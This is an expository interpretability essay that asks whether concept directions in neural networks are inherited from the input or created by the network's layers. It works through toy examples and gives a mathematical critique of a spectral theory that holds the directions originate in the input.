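# Whether concept directions in deep networks come from the input data or form inside the network

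## Concept directions, and what it means for one to come from the input

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input. In many trained networks, a human concept such as positive sentiment or the presence of a dog corresponds to a single direction in the space of these activations, meaning that inputs with the concept lie further along the direction than inputs without it. Researchers use these concept directions to monitor networks and steer their behaviour. It is less clear where the directions come from. A direction may already exist in the input data, so that the layers only have to preserve it, or the network's computation may produce it.

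In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that related pairs of words in a recurrent language model differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) later used linear classifiers to learn concept directions inside networks, and took derivatives along them to estimate how much each concept matters to a prediction.

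### Activations, embeddings and the residual stream

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if the input is (1, 2) and the layer's two units compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2$, the weighted sums are (−1, 4), and ReLU turns them into the activations (0, 4). A layer with $d$ units maps each input to a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space.

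Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a slightly different layout. Text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with an identity number. The model looks up each token's number in a table of learned vectors, called input embeddings. If "cat" is token 412 and row 412 of the table holds (0.2, −0.5, 1.0), the vector at the position of "cat" is (0.2, −0.5, 1.0) before the first block of the network. Each block computes an update and adds it to the current vector. An update of (0.1, 0.5, 0) gives (0.3, 0, 1.0). This running sum is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of transformers around it. *Talking Heads* analyzed how layers communicate in two language models and found that early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, where later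 layers read them.

### Directions, probes and singular vectors

The usual way to estimate a concept direction is to average the activations for inputs with the concept and subtract the average for inputs without it. Suppose three inputs with the concept have activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and three without it have (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), and their difference is (3, 0). A new activation of (3.5, 7) has a projection of 3.5 on this direction, which is much closer to the first group's average projection of 4 than to the second group's average of 1. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, such a projection approximately measures how strongly the concept is present.

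Training a linear probe is another way to find a concept direction. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer's activations, without letting it affect the network. For the six points above, a probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 2.5 makes no mistakes. The linear decodability of a concept at a layer is the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on.

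The difference of means and the probe's weights coincide in this example, but they are different kinds of object. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector along which a network represents a feature from the vector that recovers it. If "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (1, 1), a probe needs the weights (1, −1) to measure "cat" without interference from "happy". These weights lie at 45 degrees to the direction that "cat" adds. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes the same distinction for image networks, with one direction for writing each concept and another for reading it. The two also behave differently under a change of coordinates, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If the first coordinate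 doubles, the vector for "cat" becomes (2, 0), while the probe must become (0.5, −1) to give the same readings. Following "the direction" through a network therefore requires specifying which of the two is meant.

Garg and colleagues also show that a network can represent a concept linearly even when no linear probe recovers it well. If at most $k$ of $m$ possible features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, while a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly with $k^2$ because the other active features interfere with each reading. A poor linear probe score on the input is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the concept is absent there.

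Singular value decomposition summarises many differences at once. For example, three pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept might have activation differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Principal Paths*, stack such differences as the rows of a difference matrix. The decomposition finds the direction along which the rows have the largest sum of squared projections, then the direction with the largest sum at right angles to the first, and so on. Here the sums are 27 along the first axis and 2 along the second, and the singular values are their square roots, 5.20 and 1.41. The leading direction is (1, 0), and the spectral gap, the ratio of the two singular values, is about 3.7.

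In this case the leading direction agrees with the average difference, though it does not always. For example, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) from two pairs average to (1, 0), but their leading direction is (0, 1), because squaring removes the signs. Here the decomposition finds what varies most between the pairs rather than what they have in common.

### The linear representation hypothesis

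The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch formalised it with counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept and nothing else. For a given concept, the representation differences of all such pairs should be positive multiples of one vector. They connected this condition to whether a linear probe can measure the concept and whether adding a vector can change it.

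Few papers mean exactly the same thing by "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, which says that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, which says that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports features that no single direction captures, and the survey lists the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the dataset.

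The choice of feature alone can determine whether probes find a linear representation. When Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer trained on Othello game records, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% in a middle layer. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the board state was not represented linearly. The survey also distinguishes between how a representation forms, which includes where its direction comes from, and whether later computation uses it. A concept can become linearly decodable at a layer without any later computation depending on it.

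*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) stresses that decodability does not guarantee a single consistent direction either. A shape classifier may work on red objects and on blue objects but need a different direction for each colour. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measure this consistency with an abstraction score $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between the directions for one concept in two contexts. If "square minus circle" is (2, 0) for red objects and (1, 1) for blue ones, then $\alpha$ is 0.71. A score of 1 satisfies the formal version of the hypothesis.

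The score has a practical meaning. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for a shape probe that trains on red objects and then has to classify blue ones:

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the shape direction for blue objects, $\sigma$ is the spread of the blue objects along the probe, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the numbers above and $\sigma = 0.5$, the error is about 16%. It would be 8% if the two directions were parallel and 50%, no better than guessing, if they were at right angles.

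### Three senses of "input"

For a language model, "the direction comes from the input" can mean that it comes from the raw input, the input embeddings, or the statistics of the training corpus. The raw input is the data before any learned parameter acts on it. For text, this is the identities and positions of the tokens, and for an image, it is the pixels. The input embedding is the vector that the model looks up for each token in a table, and training shapes this table as much as any later layer. Corpus statistics, such as how often two words occur together, are not part of any particular prompt, but the model's weights depend on them.

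The gender direction shows how far apart the senses can be. One can write token identities as one-hot vectors, with a 1 in the token's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. "King" minus "queen" then occupies two coordinates and "man" minus "woman" occupies two others, so the dot product of the differences is 0. The abstraction of gender in the raw input is exactly zero, whatever the language. In a trained embedding table the same two differences can be nearly parallel. The direction is present in the embedding and absent from the raw input, and a person who says "input" without qualification can defend either answer. (A probe on one-hot vectors could memorise the gender of every word in its training list. It would have nothing to go on for a new word.)

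Some image concepts, by contrast, are linear in the raw input without any training. Average brightness, for example, is a weighted sum of pixels.

The argument that concept directions come from the corpus rests on *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which proves, in a simplified model of text generation, that linear structure follows from learning the conditional probabilities of outputs given contexts. On this account the architecture matters little. Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only the last layer. They also describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which linear relations appeared for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Whether frequency causes the linearity is still open. Even if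 it does, the corpus would explain why training produces a direction, but not where in the network it first appears. For example, a concept that depends on a whole sentence could get its direction from the corpus and still be missing from every token's embedding.

This ambiguity affects the Input-Space Linearity Hypothesis of Tian and colleagues. The hypothesis is that concept directions originate in the input and persist through the network's layers, but its formal definition places them in the embedding space.

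### What a network can change without adding information

A network that computes a fixed function of its input can get information only from that input, so finding the information there doesn't settle whether a concept direction came from the input or formed inside the network. The data processing inequality makes the limit on information precise. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ is at most that between $X$ and $Y$. As Alain and Bengio put it, "New information is never added". They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file as a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person who needed to escape the lion.

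*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding theorem for BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into one vector per word. BERT's output cannot contain more information about a linguistic property than the sentence does, and it contains exactly as much if no two words in context ever receive the same vector.

A single token position can gain information inside the network even though the sentence as a whole does not. Pimentel and colleagues use the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". The word is the same in both sentences, but after attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, its vector can reflect its grammatical role. A fair input baseline for a concept that depends on context therefore has to include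 the context.

Processing does change how usable the information is, and in what form. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a measure of information that, unlike the classical one, can rise with processing. Four quantities matter for concept directions: linear decodability, abstraction, the orientation of the direction, and the share of the activations' total variance that lies along it. Linear decodability can change greatly. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the classes of the ImageNet dataset, the error fell from 0.99 at the pixels to 0.31 at the last of the network's sixteen residual additions.

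*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) leaves linear separability unchanged as long as it does not merge distinct points, so any improvement in separability has to come from the nonlinearity. The other three quantities are easier to change. In the example of red and blue shapes, dividing the second coordinate by ten turns the two shape directions into (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), which raises the abstraction from 0.71 to 0.995 without any nonlinear step.

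### An amplified concept and a created one

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates. The first is the concept, +1 or −1, and the second is an irrelevant property such as background lighting, +3 or −3, independent of the first. The difference between the class means is (2, 0), and a probe on the first coordinate classifies every input correctly. But the concept has a variance of 1 and the lighting has a variance of 9, so the concept direction accounts for only 10% of the total variance.

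If a linear layer then multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and divides the second by 3, the activations become (±3, ±1), the difference of means becomes (6, 0), and the concept accounts for 90% of the variance. The layer has amplified a direction that the input already had. The direction has not turned, and the probe is no more accurate than before. An analyst who looked only at the largest component of variance would find lighting in the input and the concept in the layer, and might well report, wrongly, that the concept had emerged there.

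Exclusive-or, by contrast, has no concept direction in its input. The input is a pair of bits, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. That is the case at (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not at (0, 0) or (1, 1). Both pairs of points have mean (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between their means is zero. No other linear probe can separate the two pairs either. For any linear score, the scores of (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same total as those of (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two cannot both be positive while the other two are both negative. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four points right.

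One hidden layer is enough to fix this. Let its two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

| Input | Concept | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | absent | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | absent | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | present | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | present | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before the ReLU, both class means are still equal, at (0, 0), as expected from Wei and colleagues' theorem. After it, they are (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The layer has created a direction along (1, 1), and the sum of the two activations is now 0 whenever the concept is absent and 1 whenever it is present.

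The choice of estimator still matters afterwards. A layer with the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ also makes exclusive-or separable, by a probe with weights (1, −2). But the difference of class means in that layer is (0, −0.5), and along that direction the input (0, 0) gets the same score as the two inputs with the concept. Somebody who computed only the difference of means would miss the direction that the probe uses.

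Exclusive-or occurs in ordinary language. In the four phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", sentiment is positive when exactly one of "good" and "not" is present. Each word appears equally often in the positive and negative phrases. Yang and colleagues treat the same pattern as the interaction between two factors, such as the product of shape and colour when each is coded as ±1. A strong interaction component in the representation also lowers the abstraction of shape, because it makes the shape direction depend on colour.

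A network can do either of these things, so we have to ask of each concept separately whether its direction comes from the input. The answer also depends on how the input is described. If the raw data included the product $x_1 x_2$ as a third coordinate, exclusive-or would be the linear function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and the network would not need to create a direction for it.

### Four verdicts

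For a given concept, model and layer, four answers are possible. The direction is inherited if it is in the input and the network keeps it. It is amplified if the network keeps it and its share of the variance grows. It is re-encoded if the concept is linear in the input but the network moves it to a new direction. The first toy layer would have done this if it had also swapped its two outputs. The direction is created if the concept is not linear in the input but becomes linear in the network.

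Four measurements help distinguish the verdicts. An input baseline runs the probe on the raw input or on simple statistics of it. A layer-wise curve shows the probe's accuracy at each depth. An untrained control repeats the measurement on the same architecture with random weights. Tracing compares the direction at one layer with the direction at the next. The table lists the results expected under each verdict, based on the definitions. Results from real networks will be less clear-cut.

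| Verdict | Input baseline | Layer-wise probe curve | Untrained control | Traced direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | High | Flat | About as high as in the trained network | Cosine near 1 between layers, steady share of variance |
| Amplified | High | Flat, or a mild rise where noise had limited the probe | High accuracy, but no consistent growth in the share of variance | Cosine near 1, growing share of variance |
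| Re-encoded | High | Flat, perhaps with a dip during the move | High accuracy; random weights may turn the direction too | Cosine falls; an old probe fails where a newly fitted one works |
| Created | Near chance | Near chance, then a rise | Near chance if the direction depends on training | Nothing to trace before the rise |

A probe curve alone cannot separate the first three verdicts, because the curve is flat under all three. Separating them requires a traced direction. The untrained control is hardest to interpret for a created direction, because random nonlinear layers can make a concept more decodable. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe error fall from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. A high score in the untrained network, together with a low baseline, means that the architecture's nonlinear computation creates the direction without learning.

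Many concepts will fit partly in more than one row. If a probe scores 80% on the input and 97% halfway through the network, part of the concept was linear in the input and part became linear inside the network. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for such cases, which measures what a representation offers beyond a baseline such as the word embeddings. The answer can also depend on what counts as the input. For example, a gender direction may be created relative to token identities but inherited relative to the embedding table.

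The last column of the table depends on being able to compare directions at different layers. This is reasonable in the residual stream, because every block adds its output to the same running vector, so each coordinate after a block is its old value plus an update. In ResNet-50, it is reasonable only between layers with the same number of channels. The network shrinks the image and increases the number of channels at three places, and the cosine is undefined for vectors with different numbers of coordinates.

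Equal length is not enough either. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights does not change the function a network computes, but it turns the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1). Yao and colleagues therefore require an explicit map to carry a direction from one reading point to another. In the amplification example, the layer's weight matrix is such a map, and it sends (2, 0) to (6, 0). A nonlinear layer has no single matrix of this kind, only a local approximation that changes from input to input. At some places inside a transformer, angles between directions are not meaningful at all. In attention, the model compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product, so stretching the queries and compressing the keys to match does not change any output. The angle between two query directions therefore depends on the choice of weights, even among models that compute the same outputs. The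 same rescaling does not affect the residual stream.

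## The claim that the input supplies the direction and depth carries it

Tian and colleagues make the most explicit case that concept directions come from the input, with their Input-Space Linearity Hypothesis. In June 2025 they proposed that the directions are already in the raw input and that the network selectively amplifies them with depth. In a later revision, they proposed instead that the directions are in the input embeddings and that the layers steadily maintain them. A theory called the Spectral Principal Path explains how this happens by describing the concept as following the leading direction of the difference matrix from one layer to the next.

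Both wording changes weaken the claim. The question in the revision's introduction is whether linear structure comes from the learned parameters or exists in the input "prior to any learned transformation". Finding a direction in the embeddings cannot settle this, because the embeddings are learned parameters. For text, the stronger claim also fails on simple cases, since the gender direction has an abstraction of zero in the token identities.

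The revision changes "amplified" to "maintained", which replaces the amplified verdict with the less demanding inherited one. But the change is incomplete, because the revision's final proof still depends on one direction growing faster than all the others.

### The token model

The revision describes the embedding of token $i$ in a sequence as

$$x_i^{(c)} = \mu_i + c\,\alpha_i v_{\text{in}} + \epsilon_i$$

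Here $c$ is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, $\mu_i$ is the base meaning of token $i$, $v_{\text{in}}$ is a unit vector that all tokens share, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly token $i$ expresses the concept, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. If the base meaning is (0, 3), the shared direction is (1, 0) and the strength is 0.5, the two versions of the token are (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, 3), which differ by (1, 0).

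Without the noise, every pair of tokens differs by a positive multiple of $v_{\text{in}}$. This is how Park, Choe and Veitch define a linear representation, so the linear representation at the first layer is an assumption of the model. The theory only has to prove that the later layers preserve it.

The two papers use "embedding" differently. Tian and colleagues describe the embedding space as the place where contexts become vectors "before processing". In the definition they borrow from Park and colleagues, a context's embedding is the vector at the end of the network, and the model predicts the next token from the inner products between it and a vector for each possible output. The revision therefore applies a definition of linearity written for the result of the computation to its starting point.

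The model also requires the concept strength $\alpha_i$ to be positive for every token. A lookup table cannot satisfy this, because the word "the" has the same embedding in an honest sentence as in a dishonest one, so its concept strength is zero. The model can apply only to the tokens that differ between the two sentences.

Even there, the claim concerns differences within pairs and doesn't guarantee a good probe score. Suppose two tokens have base meanings at 5 and −5 along the concept direction, and the concept strength is 1. With the concept they lie at 6 and −4, and without it at 4 and −6. Both differences are 2, but no threshold along this direction classifies all four points correctly. A probe would also need other coordinates that identify the token. The hypothesis could therefore hold for a concept whose input baseline is poor.

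### What attention does to the direction

The theory follows the last token of the sequence, whose vector a language model uses to predict what comes next. The words that express the concept are often earlier in the text, so attention has to bring the signal to the end. It gives each token a weight, multiplies the token's vector by a learned value matrix $W_V$, and adds the weighted sum to the last token's vector. Substituting the token model into this update gives the difference between the average last-token vectors with and without the concept:

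$$\Delta h = 2\alpha_N v_{\text{in}} + 2s\,W_V v_{\text{in}}$$

$N$ is the last token, and $s$ is the sum of all the tokens' concept strengths, weighted by the last token's attention to each. The first term is the last token's own concept signal, which the residual connection copies unchanged. The second term has passed through $W_V$.

If both sentences of a pair end in the same full stop, the last token has no concept signal of its own, so only the term with $W_V$ is left and the new direction is $W_V v_{\text{in}}$. For example, suppose $v_{\text{in}}$ is (1, 0), the weighted sum of the strengths is 0.6, and $W_V$ turns vectors by 90 degrees. The difference at the last token is then (0, 1.2), at right angles to the direction in the embeddings. If the last token had a concept strength of 0.5, the difference would be (1, 1.2), about 50 degrees from the direction in the embeddings. In the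 full-stop case, the weights set the orientation of a signal that comes from the input, so the direction is re-encoded by the definitions of the four verdicts.

Tian and colleagues describe the signal as "linearly aggregated and amplified". The aggregation follows from the formula, but the amplification depends on the value matrix $W_V$. If $W_V$ reversed every vector, and the last token's own strength equalled the weighted sum from attention, the two contributions would cancel.

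The shared full stop also makes the two last-token vectors in each pair identical before the first block, so the difference matrix is all zeros and has no leading direction. The revision bounds the total angle between the leading directions at layer 0 and at the last layer, and that angle is undefined here. One could measure from $v_{\text{in}}$ at the concept's own position instead, but the first step would then be the turn by $W_V$, which the theory does not bound.

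Real transformers have many attention heads in each block, each with its own value matrix. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting differences can span as many dimensions as the number of heads times the number of concept tokens. They expect far fewer in practice, because the heads tend to extract similar content. If the heads differ, one block can make a consistent direction depend on context. Suppose one head sends $v_{\text{in}}$ to (1, 0) and another sends it to (0, 1). A context that weights the heads 0.9 and 0.1 produces the difference (0.9, 0.1), and swapping the weights gives (0.1, 0.9). Both contexts began with the same direction, so the abstraction falls from 1 to 0.22.

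The lemma also treats the attention weights as fixed when the concept changes, but in a trained model the weights depend on the vectors that the concept changes. If "never" receives more attention than "always", the last token takes in a different mixture of the other words, and their base meanings become part of the measured difference.

We have some reason to expect learned weights and features to match. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) tracks both over 10,000 training steps. The heads' singular vectors came to align with features one at a time, starting with those that mattered most to the loss. But the features also moved during training. A trained head may therefore align with a concept direction because the two developed together, so the match wouldn't show that the direction existed before the head learned to use it.

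### Following the difference through a block

After the first block, the theory tracks the difference $d_k$ between the two last-token vectors of each pair $k$. It approximates a block by its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that gives the block's response to a small change in its input:

$$d_k^{(l+1)} \approx J_k^{(l)} d_k^{(l)} + \xi_k^{(l)}, \qquad J_k^{(l)} = I + \Delta_k^{(l)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, $\Delta_k^{(l)}$ contains the slopes of the block's attention and its other learned operations, and $\xi_k^{(l)}$ is the error of the linear approximation. If the update is small, the new difference is close to the old one.

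The approximation is accurate for small changes, but replacing "honest" with "dishonest" may not be a small change. For a single ReLU unit with inputs of −1 and +1, the outputs are 0 and 1, so the true difference is 1. The slope at −1 gives an estimated difference of 0 and the slope at +1 gives 2, so in both cases the error is as large as the true difference.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* offers the best case for a linear treatment. For one given input, it is possible to write the whole network as a matrix that reproduces the output exactly, and the method works for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other model families. The matrix has to be recomputed for every input, however. If the two members of a pair, $x_+$ and $x_-$, have the matrices $J_+$ and $J_-$, the difference between their outputs is

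$$J_+x_+ - J_-x_- = J_+(x_+ - x_-) + (J_+ - J_-)\,x_-$$

The term $J_+(x_+ - x_-)$ carries the input difference forward. The other term exists because the network applies a different matrix to each input, which can create a new direction. For the ReLU pair, the two terms are 2 and −1. The theory places the effect of this difference between matrices in the remainder $\xi$ and assumes that $\xi$ is small. This assumption is reasonable for an inherited concept, but it rules out most of what a network would do to create one.

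The recursion also leaves out a first-order contribution from the earlier tokens. $J_k^{(l)}$ describes only how the last token's new vector depends on its own old vector. But the earlier tokens still differ between the two sentences, so attention in each later block can bring more of the concept to the last token. A complete first-order formula would add a Jacobian for each of the other positions. Without those terms, the theory can't account for a signal that first reaches the last token in layer 15.

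### How far the leading direction can turn

The main theorem bounds the angle between the leading directions of the difference matrix at successive layers. It uses Wedin's 1972 theorem, which limits how far a matrix's singular vectors can turn when another matrix is added to it. The leading direction is hard to turn when the largest singular value is well above the second, but if the two are nearly equal, a small perturbation can turn it a long way.

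Tian and colleagues treat the difference matrix at the next layer as the old matrix carried forward by the average Jacobian, plus perturbations. They impose two conditions. The spectral gap condition requires the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, to be much larger than the second, $\sigma_2$. Context incoherence requires the pairs' individual departures from the average change to scatter in many directions. Together with a small remainder, these conditions are supposed to give

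$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1' - \sigma_2'}\left(\delta + \sqrt{\eta} + \sqrt{\zeta}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the old and new leading directions, and primes mark singular values at the next layer. $\delta$ measures how far the average Jacobian turns the leading direction, $\eta$ bounds the pairs' average squared departure along any single direction, and $\zeta$ bounds the remainder. Suppose the three terms in brackets add up to 0.1 and the largest singular value is 10 at both layers. If the second singular value is 1, the sine is at most 0.11, so the direction turns by at most about 6 degrees. If the second singular value is 8, the limit rises to 30 degrees.

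The theorem assumes a leading direction but does not show that it is present in the input. A direction that a network created in layer 10 could satisfy the same conditions from layer 11 onwards, and the theorem would bound its rotation too. Exclusive-or fails the conditions at the input. The four changes that turn the concept on are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the two singular values are equal and there is no leading direction.

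The inequality also needs an assumption missing from the theorem's statement. For example, two pairs with the differences (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have the leading direction (1, 0) and a spectral gap of 10. A linear layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 100 changes the differences to (10, 100) and (−10, 100). The spectral gap is still 10, but the leading direction is now (0, 1). All three terms in brackets are zero, because the layer did not turn the old leading direction, both pairs changed by the same amount, and a linear layer has no remainder. The theorem therefore implies no rotation, but the leading direction has rotated by 90 degrees.

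The proof wrongly assumes that the leading direction after an average layer is the old one multiplied by the average Jacobian. Another direction can become the leading one, as it does here. A supporting lemma in the appendix rules this out for small updates. If the average update never exceeds a fraction $\mu$ of the length of the vector it acts on, the singular values keep their order as long as $\mu$ is below $(r-1)/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the spectral gap. This allows updates of up to about 80% of the vector's length when the gap is 10, but only a third when it is 2. The stability argument is plausible if small updates are made an explicit condition, although the exact bound would need a new derivation.

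Two of the terms also need correcting. Doubling every activation leaves all angles unchanged but doubles $\sqrt{\eta}$, so the printed bound depends on the scale of the activations. Measuring the departures relative to the typical length of a pair difference would fix this. The remainder term can be too small by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs, because errors that point the same way add up. The experiments use 80 samples per concept, which makes the factor about 9.

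### Scatter with few samples

A separate proposition supporting context incoherence assumes that the pairs' departures point in random directions. If their average squared length is $\tau^2$ and they spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, each direction accounts for only $\tau^2/d$. This is tiny in a wide network, so the departures should barely disturb the leading direction.

That calculation requires far more samples than dimensions. The activations of Mistral 7B, one of the models in the experiments, have 4,096 coordinates. Eighty vectors can span at most 80 dimensions, so some direction must receive at least $\tau^2/80$, 51 times $\tau^2/4096$. The proposition includes a correction for finite samples, but it is too small. For departures of equal length, the corrected upper limit is about $\tau^2/490$ with a stated probability of at least 73%, well below the minimum of $\tau^2/80$. The last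 line of the proof omits a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

Context incoherence can still hold with 80 samples. If each departure is as long as the concept difference and the departures scatter, their combined effect is roughly an eighth of the signal. With unlimited samples it would be one sixty-fourth. But real departures may line up along a few directions instead, for example if they mostly reflect the topic of the sentence, and then more samples would not help. Anyone using the theorem therefore has to measure the departures. Tian and colleagues likewise say that the architecture guarantees neither condition, and they present both as things to test in each network.

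### The argument for a single surviving direction

The revision multiplies the Jacobians of all the layers to get from a stable direction to a linear representation at the last layer. The singular value decomposition of a Jacobian pairs each input direction $v_k$ with an output direction $u_k$ and a stretching factor. If each layer's most-stretched output direction lines up with the next layer's most-stretched input direction, a vector's component along that path grows fastest and, after enough layers, dominates the others. Power iteration, a numerical method for finding the dominant direction of a matrix, uses the same principle. The revision concludes that the concept difference ends up along $u_1$, the last Jacobian's most-stretched output direction.

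Power iteration removes nearly all trace of the starting direction, which is a serious problem for the theory that the input supplies the direction. Suppose every layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. Let gender start along (0.2, 1) and sentiment along (0.6, −1), about 138 degrees apart. After ten layers they are at (204.8, 1) and (614.4, −1), less than half a degree apart. The linear representation hypothesis requires different concepts to keep different directions, so the power iteration argument conflicts with it. The argument also implies that the weights set the final direction, because $u_1$ is a property of the Jacobian, and that the input determines only the sign and size of the signal.

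The stability theorem does not establish the required alignment either. It concerns the singular vectors of the difference matrix, which describe how pairs of inputs differ, whereas power iteration depends on the singular vectors of the Jacobians, which describe what the layers stretch. A direction could stay fixed through every layer without being the one any layer stretches most. Tian and colleagues use the same symbols for both sets of vectors and cite the theorem as evidence about the Jacobians.

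*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) gives a direct way to measure the alignment, by rewriting one block's Jacobian in terms of another's singular vectors and checking whether the result is close to diagonal. A version of the test checks whether the output directions of one Jacobian line up with the input directions of another, as power iteration requires.

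Related evidence from weight matrices is discouraging. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the singular vectors of neighbouring layers in several larger networks, including a transformer. The vectors were not aligned at the start of training. A weak alignment among the top directions soon appeared, then became more diffuse. In the transformer, the pattern was clearest for the query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them. A weight matrix is only one part of a block's Jacobian, and the residual connection adds an identity matrix that could change the result, but these findings are a reason not to assume the alignment.

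The two halves of the theory are also in tension. Stability requires each block to change its input only a little, while power iteration requires strong, repeated stretching. If each block stretches one direction 5% more than another, then after 31 blocks the first has been stretched about 4.5 times as much as the second. That would make the first direction more prominent, but the rest of the signal would remain.

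Concepts in real language models do not always lie in the dominant, high-variance directions. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used pairs of single words to examine 27 concepts in 17 models. They compared each concept direction at the final layer with the unembedding table, which holds one learned vector for every possible output token. The concept directions lay mostly where the table's vectors vary least. On average, the highest-variance directions needed to capture half of a concept direction's squared length covered 93% of the table's variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. When they instead took differences between rows of the table, the same concepts lay in high-variance directions.

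Subtracting paired activations could cause part of this pattern, because it cancels whatever high-variance content the two words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with linear probes and with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features without using pairs, and found the same tendency. They suggest that transformers may rotate meaning into lower-variance directions during processing, which would mean that the network re-encodes these concepts. The comparison with the input is most direct in Gemma 2, which uses the same table for input and output. But the variance is measured over that table, and a concept could have low variance there and still have a large spectral gap among its own pairs. The result therefore counts against the idea that layers simply maintain an embedding direction, but not against the spectral gap condition.

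### The linear chain in the first version

The June 2025 proof treats the network as a chain of weight matrices, $W_L \cdots W_1 x$. It divides the chain into spectral paths, each taking one singular direction per layer. A path's gain is the product of its singular values and the alignments between successive directions. The proof assumes that the concept's path has a larger gain than every other path, by a margin that grows exponentially with depth, and concludes that almost all of the final representation lies along one direction.

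The proof assumes most of its conclusion. It also uses a chain of matrices, which has no nonlinearity and so, by Wei and colleagues' result on affine maps, cannot make an inseparable concept separable. Such a chain can only keep, stretch, turn or lose a direction. The proof therefore compares ways of transmitting a direction and leaves out the rival explanation, that the network creates one.

Even a perfect collapse onto one direction would not guarantee that the classes are separable. The first version argues that samples which differ only in their position along a line can be classified perfectly, but this is true only if the positions of the two classes do not overlap. An input's position also depends on its base meaning, so a sentence without the concept can easily lie further along the line than a sentence with it.

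Tian and colleagues extend the chain to residual connections by adding an identity matrix to each layer. Attention is harder because it mixes vectors across tokens while the value matrix mixes their coordinates. They acknowledge in their appendix that the linear-chain analysis does not cover the combined operation, and they rely on experiments to support the same intuition. The revision improves considerably on this with a lemma on attention and a Jacobian recursion, though both have gaps.

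### Where the hypothesis is most plausible

In the conclusion of the first version, Tian and colleagues name the hypothesis as the main limitation. They write that it "requires further empirical validation and deeper theoretical grounding", and they leave how the spectral patterns emerge during training to future work. This assessment is fair, because the theorems show only what would follow if the input had a concept direction. Independent measurements are needed to establish whether it does.

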